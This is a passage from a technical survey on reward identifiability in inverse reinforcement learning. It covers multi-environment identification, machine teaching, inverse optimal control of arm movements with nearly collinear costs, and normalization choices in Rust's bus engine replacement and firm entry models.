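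In return, the observer learns how large the loss could be before acting, and can collect more data if it is too large. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with a simulated person who values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The task is to estimate how much more this person values a policy that always steers right than one that always steers left. The true difference is 0.39. Across the rewards that fit six pieces of feedback, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The criterion returns the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary one of these rewards could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Since the range includes zero, the feedback did not determine which policy the person prefers.

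If the observer has to return a reward without knowing how it will be used, the criterion is to choose the reward that minimizes the greatest distance to any member of the set. This reward might not fit the data.

### A second map

The observer learns nothing about the lava weight from either kind of caution. To learn about it, the observer must see how the agent acts where it can choose between lava and something else. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this kind of gap experimental, because a different experiment could close it.

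Rolland and colleagues' *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a rank test for whether two environments are enough to identify a linear reward. The unknowns are the two experts' value functions, v¹ and v², and the weights. Each action a gives two blocks of linear equations, with the coefficients below. T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are the transition matrices for action a, γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors, I is the identity matrix, and fₐ holds the features of every state under action a. The signs are simplified, which doesn't affect the rank.

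| Condition | Unknowns v¹ | Unknowns v² | Unknown weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts share a reward | I − γ₁T¹ₐ | I − γ₂T²ₐ | 0 |
| The reward is linear | I − γ₁T¹ₐ | 0 | fₐ |

Stacking these blocks for all actions gives a single matrix. Let n be the number of states and d the number of linearly independent features. If the features cannot express a constant reward and the matrix has rank 2n + d, the two experts determine the reward exactly. If the features can express a constant reward, the highest possible rank is 2n + d − 1, and the experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has that rank.

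Suppose there are three cells, dirt, grass and lava, and two features, one marking grass and the other marking lava. There are 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 unknowns. On the first map, an agent on dirt or grass can choose dirt or grass as its next cell, and an agent on lava cannot leave. On the second map, grass and lava swap roles.

A change in the weights is undetectable on the first map if it is a shaping term v(s) − γv(s′). On dirt, both moves must give the same change, so v must be equal on dirt and grass. Neither feature is active on dirt, so (1 − γ)v(dirt) must be zero. Therefore v is zero on both dirt and grass, and the grass weight cannot change. On lava the agent has no choice, so v(lava) can take any value, and the lava weight is undetermined.

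Determining both weights requires a matrix of rank 8. Two experts on the first map give rank 7, while one expert on each map gives rank 8. If γ is 0.9, λ is 1, and the second expert moves from dirt to dirt 90% of the time and to lava 10% of the time, then −0.9w_lava = log 9, so the lava weight is about −2.44. Adding a feature for dirt raises the number of unknowns to 9 but leaves the rank at 8, because the features can now express a constant.

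An observer may only need to know whether the remaining ambiguity matters on one new map. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the old experts gives optimal behaviour in a new environment exactly when an expert there would add no further information about the reward. In the example, the first map alone does not meet this condition for the second map. In their model of an investing firm, experts at volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 met it for a volatility of 0.6.

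### Choosing tasks and waiting for mistakes

Amin and colleagues study how many environments a learner needs when an optimal human's fixed preferences combine with a known reward for each task. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can use a binary search. In every state, the human can stay or move to a reference state with a reward of zero. If the task adds a bonus of 0.5 for being on lava and the human still leaves, the lava reward is at most −0.5. The next task's bonus is 0.75, and so on. Each task halves the range for every state at once, so after seven tasks a range that began as −1 to 1 is about 0.016 wide. The number of demonstrations grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error, and does not depend on the number of states.

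The bonuses work only if the human can reach or avoid lava. Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that can change the task reward but not the environment. Such a learner may never determine the weights along an unidentified direction. If no such direction exists, they measure how much the features vary across policies by a "spread" score, which is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the policies' feature vectors after subtracting their mean. The bound on the error is inversely proportional to this score, so a feature that hardly varies is almost as bad as one that never does.

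A learner that can't choose its tasks can still limit its mistakes. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the weights still possible, and proposes the best policy for the weights at the centre. If the human finds that policy worse than the best one by more than ε, the human demonstrates a better one. The demonstration rules out the centre and everything on one side of a plane through it, and the learner encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. Every such mistake multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), which leads to a limit of

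2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

mistakes. With 10 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case any learner makes a number of mistakes of order d log(1/ε), so some growth with the number of features is unavoidable.

The learner can stay within the limit on mistakes without knowing all the weights. If no task ever involves lava, its weight remains unknown but causes no mistakes. The first task with lava may well cause one, but in the basic version the human checks a proposed policy, so the learner can discover the mistake without the robot driving into lava.

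### Teaching with several maps and kinds of feedback

A teacher who already knows the true weights can look for a small set of maps that leaves the learner with little uncertainty about them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends Brown and Niekum's teaching method from one map to many and from demonstrations to four kinds of feedback. The teacher can demonstrate a path, compare two paths, correct the robot's path, or press an emergency stop. If the teacher is perfectly rational, all four imply inequalities of the form w·(Φ⁺ − Φ⁻) ≥ 0, where Φ⁺ and Φ⁻ are the feature totals of the better and worse path.

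Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback of all four kinds on one map can leave the reward ambiguous. On a map without lava, the lava total is zero for every path, so any lava weight satisfies all the inequalities. A second map where paths differ in lava can rule out some of these weights. The proof changes the true weights in a direction in which paths on the first map do not differ. This preserves every preference on the first map, and a large enough change reverses one on the second.

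One measure of the remaining ambiguity is the volume of the cone of consistent weights inside a ball of radius one. With two features, the ball is a disk and the cone is a wedge. The volume is reported as the share of points in a dense grid over the disk that satisfy every inequality. By this measure, the 21-degree wedge from Brown and Niekum's six-square grid has a volume of about 0.06. With more features, a flat set of weights would have zero volume, as it did in the older volume method.

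Larian and colleagues estimated the volume on one small map for budgets of 1 to 20 pieces of feedback, with 100 random draws for each budget. Demonstrations left the smallest volume at every budget. A single demonstration narrowed the weights to a thin wedge, because it compares the chosen action with the alternatives in every state along the path. Comparisons left a wide wedge at first but nearly matched demonstrations after 15 to 20. For corrections and emergency stops, the volume levelled off early, since each new one tends to repeat information from earlier ones. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest volume, because they can also rank bad paths against each other.

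The width of the wedge also depends on the map's layout. On 200 random maps of six squares, complete optimal demonstrations left a thin wedge on some and a very wide one on others. The wide wedges typically came from maps with many grey squares, where the features of the optimal paths were harder to tell apart.

The teaching algorithm first lists every inequality that any feedback on any training map could provide. It then covers the list step by step, as Brown and Niekum's algorithm does, but picks maps first and then feedback on those maps. Larian and colleagues tested it on 50 ordinary 6 by 6 grids and 50 lava grids, holding out 10 of each for testing, and repeated everything with 10 random seeds. In the lava grids, the true weights were −1 for distance to the goal, −8 for being on lava, −2 for being next to lava and −0.05 for each step. A comparison method spread the same amount of feedback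 uniformly at random. The table gives the average number of maps each method used.

| Feedback | Ordinary grids, algorithm | Ordinary grids, random | Lava grids, algorithm | Lava grids, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The algorithm used only slightly fewer maps in most cases, but it chose the maps and feedback better. It covered every inequality on the list, while random feedback covered a small fraction. On held-out maps, the rewards it taught led to no loss on the ordinary grids and almost none on the lava grids. Random feedback led to larger losses. In a breakdown of the 50 lava grids, the average loss was 0.188 with emergency stops and zero with each of the other three kinds of feedback.

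With random feedback, however, stops did better than comparisons on the lava grids. Stops tended to occur just before the robot entered lava, so they gave information about the most important weight. Two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so most comparisons gave no information about that weight.

These results depend on a teacher who knows the true weights, never errs, and has a list of maps that already includes lava. The held-out maps had new layouts but the same four features. The experiments therefore show how to teach a reward that carries over to new layouts of known hazards. They do not address Alice's problem, which was that she did not know she needed to include lava.

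## Human movement: nearly collinear features and few demonstrations

No demonstration can determine the weight of a feature that never varies. If a feature varies, but almost always together with another one, demonstrations can determine its weight in principle, though it may take thousands of them. Research on human movement often has this problem, because the features it uses overlap and some studies fit the weights to a single movement.

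A person reaching for a cup could move their arm in many ways, yet people tend to make smooth and fairly similar movements. Biomechanics researchers explain this by assuming that people minimize a weighted sum of quantities such as torque, energy and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). They infer the weights from recorded movements, a form of IRL they call inverse optimal control.

A continuous movement tells the observer more than a choice between a few routes. If the movement s minimizes Σ wₖCₖ(s), no small change in s can lower the sum, so the gradients of the costs must cancel:

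Σₖ wₖ ∇Cₖ(s) = 0

Constraints, such as the hand having to end at the target, add extra terms. An optimal expert therefore supplies equations here instead of inequalities, and these often determine every weight except for the overall scale. But Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) show in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* that many different weightings can fit one optimal movement, for example when the weights of five costs have to be inferred from a movement described by three numbers.

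### A simulated arm with known weights

*On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* (Colombel, Daney and Charpillet, 2022) tested the method on simulated movements whose true weights were known. *Analyse du mouvement humain pour l'assistance à la personne* (Colombel, 2022) describes the experiment in full. A two-link arm turns each of its two joints by 90 degrees. The eight candidate costs are the squared torque, jerk, acceleration and power at each joint. The researchers chose ten sets of weights, computed the optimal movement for each, and tried to recover the weights from that movement.

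They put the gradients of the costs and constraints into a matrix J and looked for the vector that J shrinks the most, which is the singular vector with the smallest singular value. If that value is zero, the gradients cancel exactly. With noise it is never zero, so Colombel's measure of conditioning is the position of the largest drop between successive singular values. A drop just before the last value means that one set of weights fits clearly better than the others. An earlier drop means that several very different sets fit almost equally well. This happened for one of the ten movements even without noise.

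The table gives averages over the ten movements for the case without noise. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the true and recovered weights, so 1 is a perfect match. The movement error is a root-mean-square difference over angles, velocities and accelerations.

| Costs given to the observer | Similarity of weights | Movement error |
|---|---|---|
| The original eight | 1.00 | 0.000033 |
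| Six irrelevant ones added | 1.00 | 0.000036 |
| A rescaled copy of one added | 0.15 | 140 |
| One missing | 0.78 | 2.8 × 10⁵¹ |

The rescaled copy is exactly collinear with the original, and the method worked again once the researchers detected and removed it. The absurd error in the last row comes from weights with the wrong sign, which reward the arm for incurring a cost instead of penalizing it. Colombel concludes that an observer should include as many costs as possible while checking for exact dependencies. But the tests behind that advice had no noise, and without noise even nearly collinear costs are easy to tell apart.

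The researchers then added random errors, in one series with the same variance for angles, velocities and accelerations. The recovered weights became useless beyond a variance of 0.001 for two of the movements, 0.01 for seven and 0.1 for one. The most robust movement minimized torque alone. Another, which mainly minimized acceleration, had a similarity of 0.782 at a variance of 0.001, so its weights were off by 39 degrees, yet the movement error was 0.069. For a third movement, by contrast, similarity rose to 0.953 at the highest noise level while the movement error exceeded 10¹², probably because a small weight had the wrong sign, which barely affects the similarity score.

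In the more realistic series, only the angles had errors, and the researchers computed velocities and accelerations from them. Four of the most robust movements had a movement error of about 0.01 when the angle error was about 0.06 degrees, but more than 10,000 when it was 0.18 degrees. Differentiation greatly amplifies noise. At 100 samples per second, an error of 0.06 degrees in each angle becomes an error of about 24 radians per second squared in acceleration, while the acceleration in a smooth 90-degree turn lasting 1.2 seconds peaks at about 6. Errors in real measurements are much larger, and Bečanović, Miller and colleagues mention several degrees at the hip during walking. Colombel recommends filtering the recordings, but filtering also makes the movement look smoother than it was, which could bias the weights towards smoothness.

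Part of this fragility comes from the method, which minimizes the violation of the gradient equation. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues note that such methods are statistically inconsistent, so with noisy data the estimated weights may not approach the true ones however much data the observer collects. The alternative is to find the weights whose optimal movement is closest to the recorded one. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, did this for a similar simulated arm with five costs: joint velocity, torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and torque change. They added noise of 0.1 to 10 degrees to each joint, and only a few combinations of noise levels led to large errors in the weights.

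In some of those cases the recovered movement was still close to the true one. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet blame correlated costs, such as joint velocity and joint jerk. Changing the weights hardly changed the movement but made it fit the noise slightly better. They call this overfitting and suggest training on more than one movement. The test used one movement and one set of true weights, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

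### Why different weights predict the same movement

Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach*, derive how an optimal movement responds to its weights. Without constraints, a small change Δw in the weights changes the movement by

Δs ≈ −M⁻¹ Σₖ Δwₖ ∇Cₖ(s)

where M is the matrix of second derivatives of the total cost. The weights affect the movement only through this sum of gradients. If two costs have almost parallel gradients, an increase in one weight and a matching decrease in the other nearly cancel. Costs of movement often have this property, because smoothing out a jerky movement lowers its acceleration, jerk and torque change all at once.

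Suppose a joint turns by 90 degrees, from rest to rest, as t runs from 0 to 1. If the person minimizes squared acceleration, the fraction of the turn completed at time t is 3t² − 2t³. If the person minimizes squared jerk, and acceleration is also zero at both ends, the fraction is 10t³ − 15t⁴ + 6t⁵. Moving all the weight from acceleration to jerk therefore changes the joint's angle by at most 4.8 degrees at any time, with a root-mean-square difference of 3.2 degrees.

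Errors in fitting real movements can be larger than that. Dahmani and colleagues fitted seven costs to one person's recorded pointing movements from five starting postures, using an older method and their own new one. Apart from one posture that both methods fitted badly, the joint angles were off by about 4 degrees on average. For four of the postures, both methods gave the largest weight to the distance between the hand and the target. For the other, the two methods returned quite different weights. Dahmani and colleagues suspect that the fitting problem has several local minima for that posture, so near collinearity may not be the whole explanation. No one knows the person's true weights, and the agreement between the methods is weak evidence that they found them, because both assume the same costs and the same model of the arm.

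### Two features and a hundred demonstrations

The size of the error is easiest to calculate for a soft-optimal expert. Suppose λ is 1, moves are deterministic and all demonstrations start in the same place. The observer has scaled two features so that the total of each has a variance of 1 across the expert's demonstrations, and the two totals have a correlation of 0.99. As with the taxi routes, the curvature of the fitting problem is the covariance matrix of these totals:

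H = [ 1, 0.99 ; 0.99, 1 ]

With n demonstrations, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is approximately H⁻¹/n, and

H⁻¹ = 50.25 × [ 1, −0.99 ; −0.99, 1 ]

With 100 demonstrations, each weight has a variance of 0.5025 and so a standard error of 0.71. The table compares this with uncorrelated features.

| Quantity | Standard error, correlation 0.99 | Standard error, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
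| w₁ or w₂ alone | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| w₁ + w₂ | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| w₁ − w₂ | 1.41 | 0.14 |

Because the two features nearly always rise together, every demonstration tests the sum of their weights. The correlation therefore makes the estimate of the sum slightly more precise, but it makes the estimate of the difference between the weights ten times less precise. An observer would need 5,025 demonstrations to reduce the standard error of each weight to 0.10.

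If the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), an estimate of (1.2, −0.2) would not be unusual. Researchers often require weights on costs to be non-negative, which hides the problem. In this example, that requirement would set one of the two equally important weights to exactly zero in about 48% of samples. In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) found weights of exactly zero on torque, torque change and effort for a typical person reaching with one arm. Those zeros may be correct, but such a zero is poor evidence that a person doesn't care about a cost if another cost in the model is nearly collinear with it.

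### Accurate behaviour, inaccurate weights

The formula H⁻¹/n is a special case. In their 2026 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour start from a classical result that holds for large n even if the model is wrong, in which the covariance of the estimates is

H⁻¹GH⁻¹ / n

Here G is the covariance matrix of the feature totals in the expert's demonstrations. If the model is correct and the environment is deterministic, G = λH and the formula reduces to λH⁻¹/n. In a random environment, G also includes variation from the environment, which makes the estimates noisier. Fitting the probabilities of the expert's actions instead of its average feature totals could avoid this added noise, but it makes the fitting problem nonconvex.

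To measure the error, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the Hessian norm. If Δ is the error in the weights, its squared Hessian norm is ΔᵀHΔ, which counts an error only as far as it changes behaviour. For large n, its average is

tr(GH⁻¹) / n

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With d features, a correct model and a deterministic environment, this equals λd/n. In the example it is 2/100 = 0.02, while the ordinary squared error, Δ₁² + Δ₂², averages 1.005. The ratio is about 50 because H has eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01, and most of the error lies in the direction of the small one.

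Their Theorem 4.4 turns this into a guarantee for a finite number of demonstrations. Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of H and let B be a bound on the size of the feature totals. If n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared error in the Hessian norm is at most a constant times

tr(GH⁻¹) log(1/δ) / n + B² log²(1/δ) / (m n²)

The theorem also shows that dividing this error by λ gives, up to constant factors, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the behaviour that the estimated weights predict and the behaviour that the best weights predict. This divergence is the average loss in log probability per demonstration. In the example it is about d/(2n) = 0.01, so the learned model typically gives a new demonstration a probability about 1% too low. The observer predicts the expert equally well whether the correlation is 0 or 0.99, although the individual weights are seven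 times less precise at 0.99.

Near collinearity does increase the number of demonstrations the guarantee requires, which is inversely proportional to m. With the other quantities unchanged, an m of 0.01 requires 100 times as many demonstrations as an m of 1. The theorem's constants are unspecified, so we cannot tell whether 100 demonstrations are enough in the example. Someone who fits seven costs to one recorded movement certainly shouldn't rely on the guarantee.

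Theorem 4.5 limits how accurately any algorithm can recover the weights from the same data. Suppose the observer already knows that the true weights lie in some small region. For any estimation method and any sufficiently large n, that region contains weights for which the squared error in the Hessian norm is at least a constant times λd/n, with probability at least one half. In a deterministic environment with a correct model, this lower bound matches the upper bound apart from logarithmic factors. An observer who wants much better estimates therefore needs different data or further assumptions.

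The weights matter when the features no longer vary together. If a new task has uncorrelated features with the same variances, the Hessian norm is close to ordinary length, so the relevant average squared error is about 1 instead of 0.02.

### Remedies and their biases

Varying the tasks helps most. If ten of the 100 demonstrations come from tasks in which the features are uncorrelated, the standard error of w₁ − w₂ falls from 1.41 to 0.43. The original task alone would require 1,090 demonstrations for the same precision. For arm movements, the observer could change the load, speed or starting posture, and use the formula for Δs to check in advance which changes separate the costs.

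Pooling tasks introduces no bias if the person has the same weights in all of them. If the weights differ between tasks, the pooled estimate can be far from their even average. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0) in the old task and (0, 1) in the new one, with half the demonstrations from each. In the quadratic approximation behind these standard errors, the pooled estimate is about (0.01, 0.99). The estimated difference between the two features' weights comes almost entirely from the new task, because the old one contains so little information about it. Predictions for the old task are barely less accurate, so the observer may never notice that the weights changed. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet point out that people's objectives may vary over time and from one repetition of a movement to the next.

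An observer who can't vary the tasks can drop a feature. With w₂ removed, the estimate of w₁ has a standard error of 0.10, but it converges to w₁ + 0.99w₂ because the remaining feature absorbs the effect of the missing one. For true weights of (0.5, 0.5), it converges to 0.995. Predictions in the old task improve, with the average divergence falling from 0.01 to about 0.0075. Dropping the second feature improves them whenever w₂ is smaller in magnitude than its standard error, 0.71. The remaining weight stands for both features, so calling it the weight on acceleration, for example, would be misleading.

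Dahmani and colleagues propose finding a minimal, well-conditioned set of costs automatically from the matrix M. But conditioning alone can't show whether a cost is dispensable, and Colombel's test with a missing cost shows how bad the results can be when a needed cost is left out. As a partial safeguard, Bečanović, Miller and colleagues compute the distance from the recorded movement to the nearest movement that some weighting of the chosen costs can explain. A large distance rules out the set of costs, but a small one doesn't show that the set is right, since a set containing a nearly collinear substitute would also give a small distance.

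A ridge penalty on the squared weights keeps both features. Suppose the observer subtracts ½(w₁² + w₂²) from the log-likelihood of the 100 demonstrations. The estimated sum shrinks by only 0.5%, but the difference shrinks by half, and so does its standard error. True weights of (1, 0) give an average estimate of about (0.75, 0.25). The penalty biases the two weights towards each other by an amount that depends on the features' units. It still reduces the average squared error of the difference unless the true difference is larger than about 2.4. Choosing the strength of the penalty by testing predictions on new demonstrations from the same task doesn't help much, because those predictions barely depend on the difference.

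Another way to make weights easier to interpret is to report each cost's share of the total cost, as Berret and colleagues do. In their typical subject, energy made up 58% of the total on average and joint acceleration 28%. A cost that favours short paths made up less than 1% despite its sizeable weight. Shares do not depend on the costs' units, but they can still shift between nearly collinear costs. Berret and colleagues note that joint acceleration and joint jerk both measure smoothness at the joints, so their combined share is probably more reliable than either share alone.

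The same idea applies to weights. In the two-feature example, an observer could report w₁ + w₂ as 1.0 ± 0.2 and w₁ − w₂ as 0 ± 2.8, using 95% intervals. Reporting them this way adds no bias to the estimates, but the intervals are valid only if the model is correct. If the model is wrong, the formula with G still gives the right width for large n, but the interval is centred on the best-fitting weights, which may not be the person's own.

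A small flaw in the model or the measurements can move those best-fitting weights a long way. Suppose an omitted influence raises the average total of the first feature by 0.01 and lowers that of the second by 0.01, a hundredth of a standard deviation each. The best-fitting weights then change by H⁻¹ times this shift, which is about +1 for w₁ and −1 for w₂, while their sum stays the same. More demonstrations of the same kind would make the observer more confident in these wrong values.

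## Bus engine replacement: fixing level and scale

Before looking at any data, researchers who estimate rewards often settle part of the ambiguity by setting one cost to zero or fixing the variance of a random term. A well-known example from economics is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, in which Rust (1987) inferred the costs behind the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust called this the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research.

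### Keep or replace

Zurcher supplied records on 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. Rust estimated the costs from 104 of these buses, which gave 8,156 monthly observations. Each month, Zurcher either kept a bus's engine or replaced it with a rebuilt one. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles. On the 67 newest buses, mileage stayed within the same step in 30% of months, rose by one step in 69%, and by two in 1%.

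With x for the number of steps, the rewards for one month are

keep: −θx + ε₀

replace: −RC + ε₁

The two weights to infer are θ, the monthly running cost that each step adds, and RC, the cost of a replacement. The terms ε₀ and ε₁ stand for things that Zurcher knew and Rust did not, such as a driver's report that a bus was running badly or a shortage of free service bays. Without these terms, the best policy would replace every engine at the same mileage, but the actual replacements happened at between about 82,000 and 387,000 miles.

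Rust assumed that new values of the two terms are drawn each month from an extreme-value distribution, so the probability of a replacement follows the formula for a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1. Zurcher takes the best action every month, and his choices look random only to someone who can't see ε₀ and ε₁. To fit the weights, Rust's program tried many values of θ and RC, solved the replacement problem for each, and kept the values that made the recorded choices most probable.

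### Scale: dollars from an outside price

A soft-optimal expert's choices determine the scale of the weights only relative to the scale of the randomness, so Rust fixed the variance of each random term at π²/6, about 1.64. The resulting weights have no unit. For the newest buses, RC is 11.73 and θ is 0.00483.

To convert the estimates into dollars, Rust used the company's own figures, in which replacing an engine on these buses cost $9,499 for parts and labour. One unit of reward is then worth 9,499 / 11.73, or about $810, and each 5,000 miles adds $3.91 to the monthly running cost. (Rust prints $3.75, which doesn't quite match the published estimates.) Each random term has a standard deviation of about $1,040.

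As with the taxi weights in seconds, every converted figure depends on one outside number. If a replacement also cost the company $1,000 in lost service, one unit would be worth $895, the running cost would rise by $4.32 per 5,000 miles, and the model would fit the choices equally well.

Rust's model also assumes a distribution for the random terms. Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, re-estimated the model without assuming a particular distribution. They found that the assumed distribution can considerably affect the estimated rewards but, for most states, can have little effect on the choices predicted after a policy change.

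### The discount factor

Rust also had to choose a discount factor, which sets how much Zurcher cared about later months. The table compares a monthly factor of 0.9999 with a factor of 0, at which the manager ignores the future. The dollar figures are based on replacement costs of $9,499 for the newest buses and $7,513 for the 37 buses from 1975.

| Buses | Discount factor | RC | θ | Added monthly cost per 5,000 miles | Log-likelihood |
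|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0.9999 | 11.73 | 0.0048 | $3.91 | −2,708.4 |
| Newest | 0 | 8.30 | 0.1099 | $126 | −2,710.7 |
| 1975 | 0.9999 | 10.08 | 0.0023 | $1.71 | −3,304.2 |
| 1975 | 0 | 7.64 | 0.0715 | $70 | −3,306.0 |

Zurcher replaced engines on the newer buses about 57,600 miles earlier, even though each replacement cost 25% more. According to the estimates with the higher discount factor, he did so because the newer buses' running costs rose more than twice as fast.

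Changing the discount factor changes θ by a factor of more than 20 but barely changes the fit. A manager who ignores the future replaces an engine only if this month's running cost justifies it, so the running cost has to rise steeply. Rust concluded that the data clearly reject a discount factor of zero, with p-values of 0.029 for the newest buses and 0.053 for the 1975 ones. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, questions how clear this is and reports two types of errors in the original analysis. According to the paper's replication files, discrepancies in the data processing changed the estimates modestly and left the p-values essentially the same.

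Even this weak evidence depends on assuming that running costs rise linearly with mileage. For the newest buses, the gap in log-likelihood between the two discount factors is 2.4 with a linear cost, 0.1 with a cubic one, and zero if the cost can be any function of mileage. Rust acknowledges that choices alone cannot identify the discount factor and relies on plausibility instead. With a discount factor of zero, an engine with 300,000 miles would cost about $7,500 a month more to run than a new one.

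Both versions predict the same number of replacements at the actual price, but the version that ignores the future predicts a much stronger response to a price change.

### Level: two assumptions

Zurcher's choices show only how running costs rise with mileage, so Rust set the cost at zero mileage to zero. The missing constant would affect those choices only if the company could also retire a bus for a known sum, an option like the exit in the highway example.

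Rust's model also assumes that a replacement costs the same at every mileage, which restricts the reward more than the first assumption does. Without it, potential-based shaping would leave one free number for each of the 90 mileage steps. After a replacement, next month's mileage x′ has the same distribution whatever the old engine's mileage was, so γE[v(x′)] in the shaping term v(x) − γE[v(x′)] is constant. If the replacement cost cannot vary with mileage, v(x) cannot vary either, and only a harmless constant remains free.

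*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) points out that replacement costs may vary with mileage, for instance because an old engine's resale value does. Suppose this value falls by $100 for every 5,000 miles. Each mile then adds to the cost of the next replacement. Since the buses cover the same distance under any policy, the company can postpone this extra cost but not avoid it. With a discount factor of 0.9999, postponing $100 by a month saves one cent. A company with this extra cost, and with running costs that rise by one cent more per 5,000 miles, would therefore make the same choices as a company with neither, apart from effects at the top of the mileage range.

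### Same choices, different predictions

A smaller example shows how such differences affect predictions. Suppose an engine is either new or old. Next month it will be old if the company keeps it and new if the company replaces it. The discount factor is 0.9, λ is 1, and the company replaces 10% of new engines and 50% of old ones each month.

One observer follows Rust and assumes that running a new engine costs nothing and that replacing an engine costs the same whatever its age. Another uses a common convention in economics and sets the reward of one action, here keeping the engine, to zero in every state. Each observer can then solve for the remaining rewards.

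| Convention | Keep new | Keep old | Replace new | Replace old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal replacement costs | 0 | −2.20 | −3.65 | −3.65 |
| Keeping is always zero | 0 | 0 | −1.67 | 0.53 |

Both sets of rewards reproduce the 10% and the 50% exactly. In the first, the company replaces old engines because they are expensive to run. In the second, old engines cost no more to run than new ones, and the company gains something from the replacement itself.

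Suppose the workshop receives faulty parts, so that every engine counts as old next month even if the company has just replaced it. Both actions then lead to the same future, so only the immediate rewards matter. For an old engine, the first observer assigns a reward of −3.65 to replacing and −2.20 to keeping, and predicts a replacement with probability 1/(1 + e^1.45), or 19%. The second assigns 0.53 to replacing and 0 to keeping, and predicts 63%. The two observers therefore disagree about whether the faulty parts make replacements more or less common.

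The next table adds two other changes, with the original transitions.

| Change | Old engines replaced, equal replacement costs | Old engines replaced, keeping is always zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Add 1 to the reward of every replacement | 67% | 67% |
| Halve the reward or cost of every replacement | 78% | 48% |
| Faulty replacement engines | 19% | 63% |

The lump sum is safe because it raises both observers' rewards by the same amount, so the difference between them is still a shaping term. Halving raises the first observer's reward for replacing an old engine by 1.82 but lowers the second observer's by 0.26. Faulty parts change the transitions but not the rewards. The difference between the rewards was a shaping term only for the old transitions, so it no longer cancels over time.

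Kalouptsidi and colleagues turn this into a test. Let r_K and r_R be the vectors of rewards for keeping and replacing in each state, and T_K and T_R the transition matrices. The rewards that fit the observed choices are exactly those with

r_R = M r_K + b, where M = (I − γT_R)(I − γT_K)⁻¹

The vector b depends on the choice probabilities and the transitions, both of which are known. The observer can pick any r_K, which then determines r_R. If only the transitions change, the predicted behaviour is independent of the normalization exactly when M stays the same. In the example, M has rows (0.1, 0.9) and (−0.9, 1.9) before the change and is the identity matrix afterwards, so the predicted behaviour depends on the normalization.

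The same reasoning applies to the company whose old engines lose resale value. If its buses drove twice as far each month, it would still behave like a company without that loss. But if rebuilt engines came with 50,000 miles of wear, each would be worth $1,000 less at the next replacement, and the company would replace engines as if each replacement cost about $1,000 more.

### Firms that enter and leave a market

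Economists have studied these effects most closely for firms that decide whether to be active in a market. A firm pays an entry cost when it starts and a fixed cost while it operates, and receives a scrap value when it closes. *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) shows that an observer cannot determine all three from entry and exit decisions, even if the observer knows the firm's operating profits. The observer can determine certain combinations, such as the entry cost minus the scrap value. Most applications set the scrap value to zero, and others set the fixed cost to zero.

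In a simulation by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, the true entry cost is 9, the fixed cost 5.5 and the scrap value 10, with a discount factor of 0.95. If the observer sets the scrap value to zero, the estimated entry cost is −0.5, which is the true entry cost minus next period's scrap value, discounted to 9.5. If the observer sets the fixed cost to zero, the estimate is 113.5, which is the true entry cost plus all discounted future fixed costs. The table shows the probability that an outside firm enters when demand is low.

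| Change | True rewards | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry cost falls by 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry cost falls by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| All demand levels become equally likely | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

A 10% cut in the true entry cost is a cut of 0.9, so the second and third rows describe the same policy. An observer who knows the amount in money predicts its effect correctly under any normalization, but one who applies the percentage to an estimated cost may get the direction of the effect wrong. For Rust's buses, a 10% rise in replacement costs is $950 if the company's $9,499 is the full cost at every mileage. The observer still needs the right scale to convert $950 into units of reward.

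The last row is a change in transition probabilities, yet all three predictions agree. This is because demand affects only operating profits, which the observer knows, and not the unknown costs. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki simulate a case where the changing variable does affect the unknown costs. The entry cost and the scrap value both rise with the price of land, and the process that generates land prices changes so that the average falls by 10%. At any given current price, firms now expect lower prices later, so outsiders put off entering and active firms are quicker to sell. An observer who has set the scrap value to zero wrongly predicts more entry and less exit at every land price.

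### Convention or assumption?

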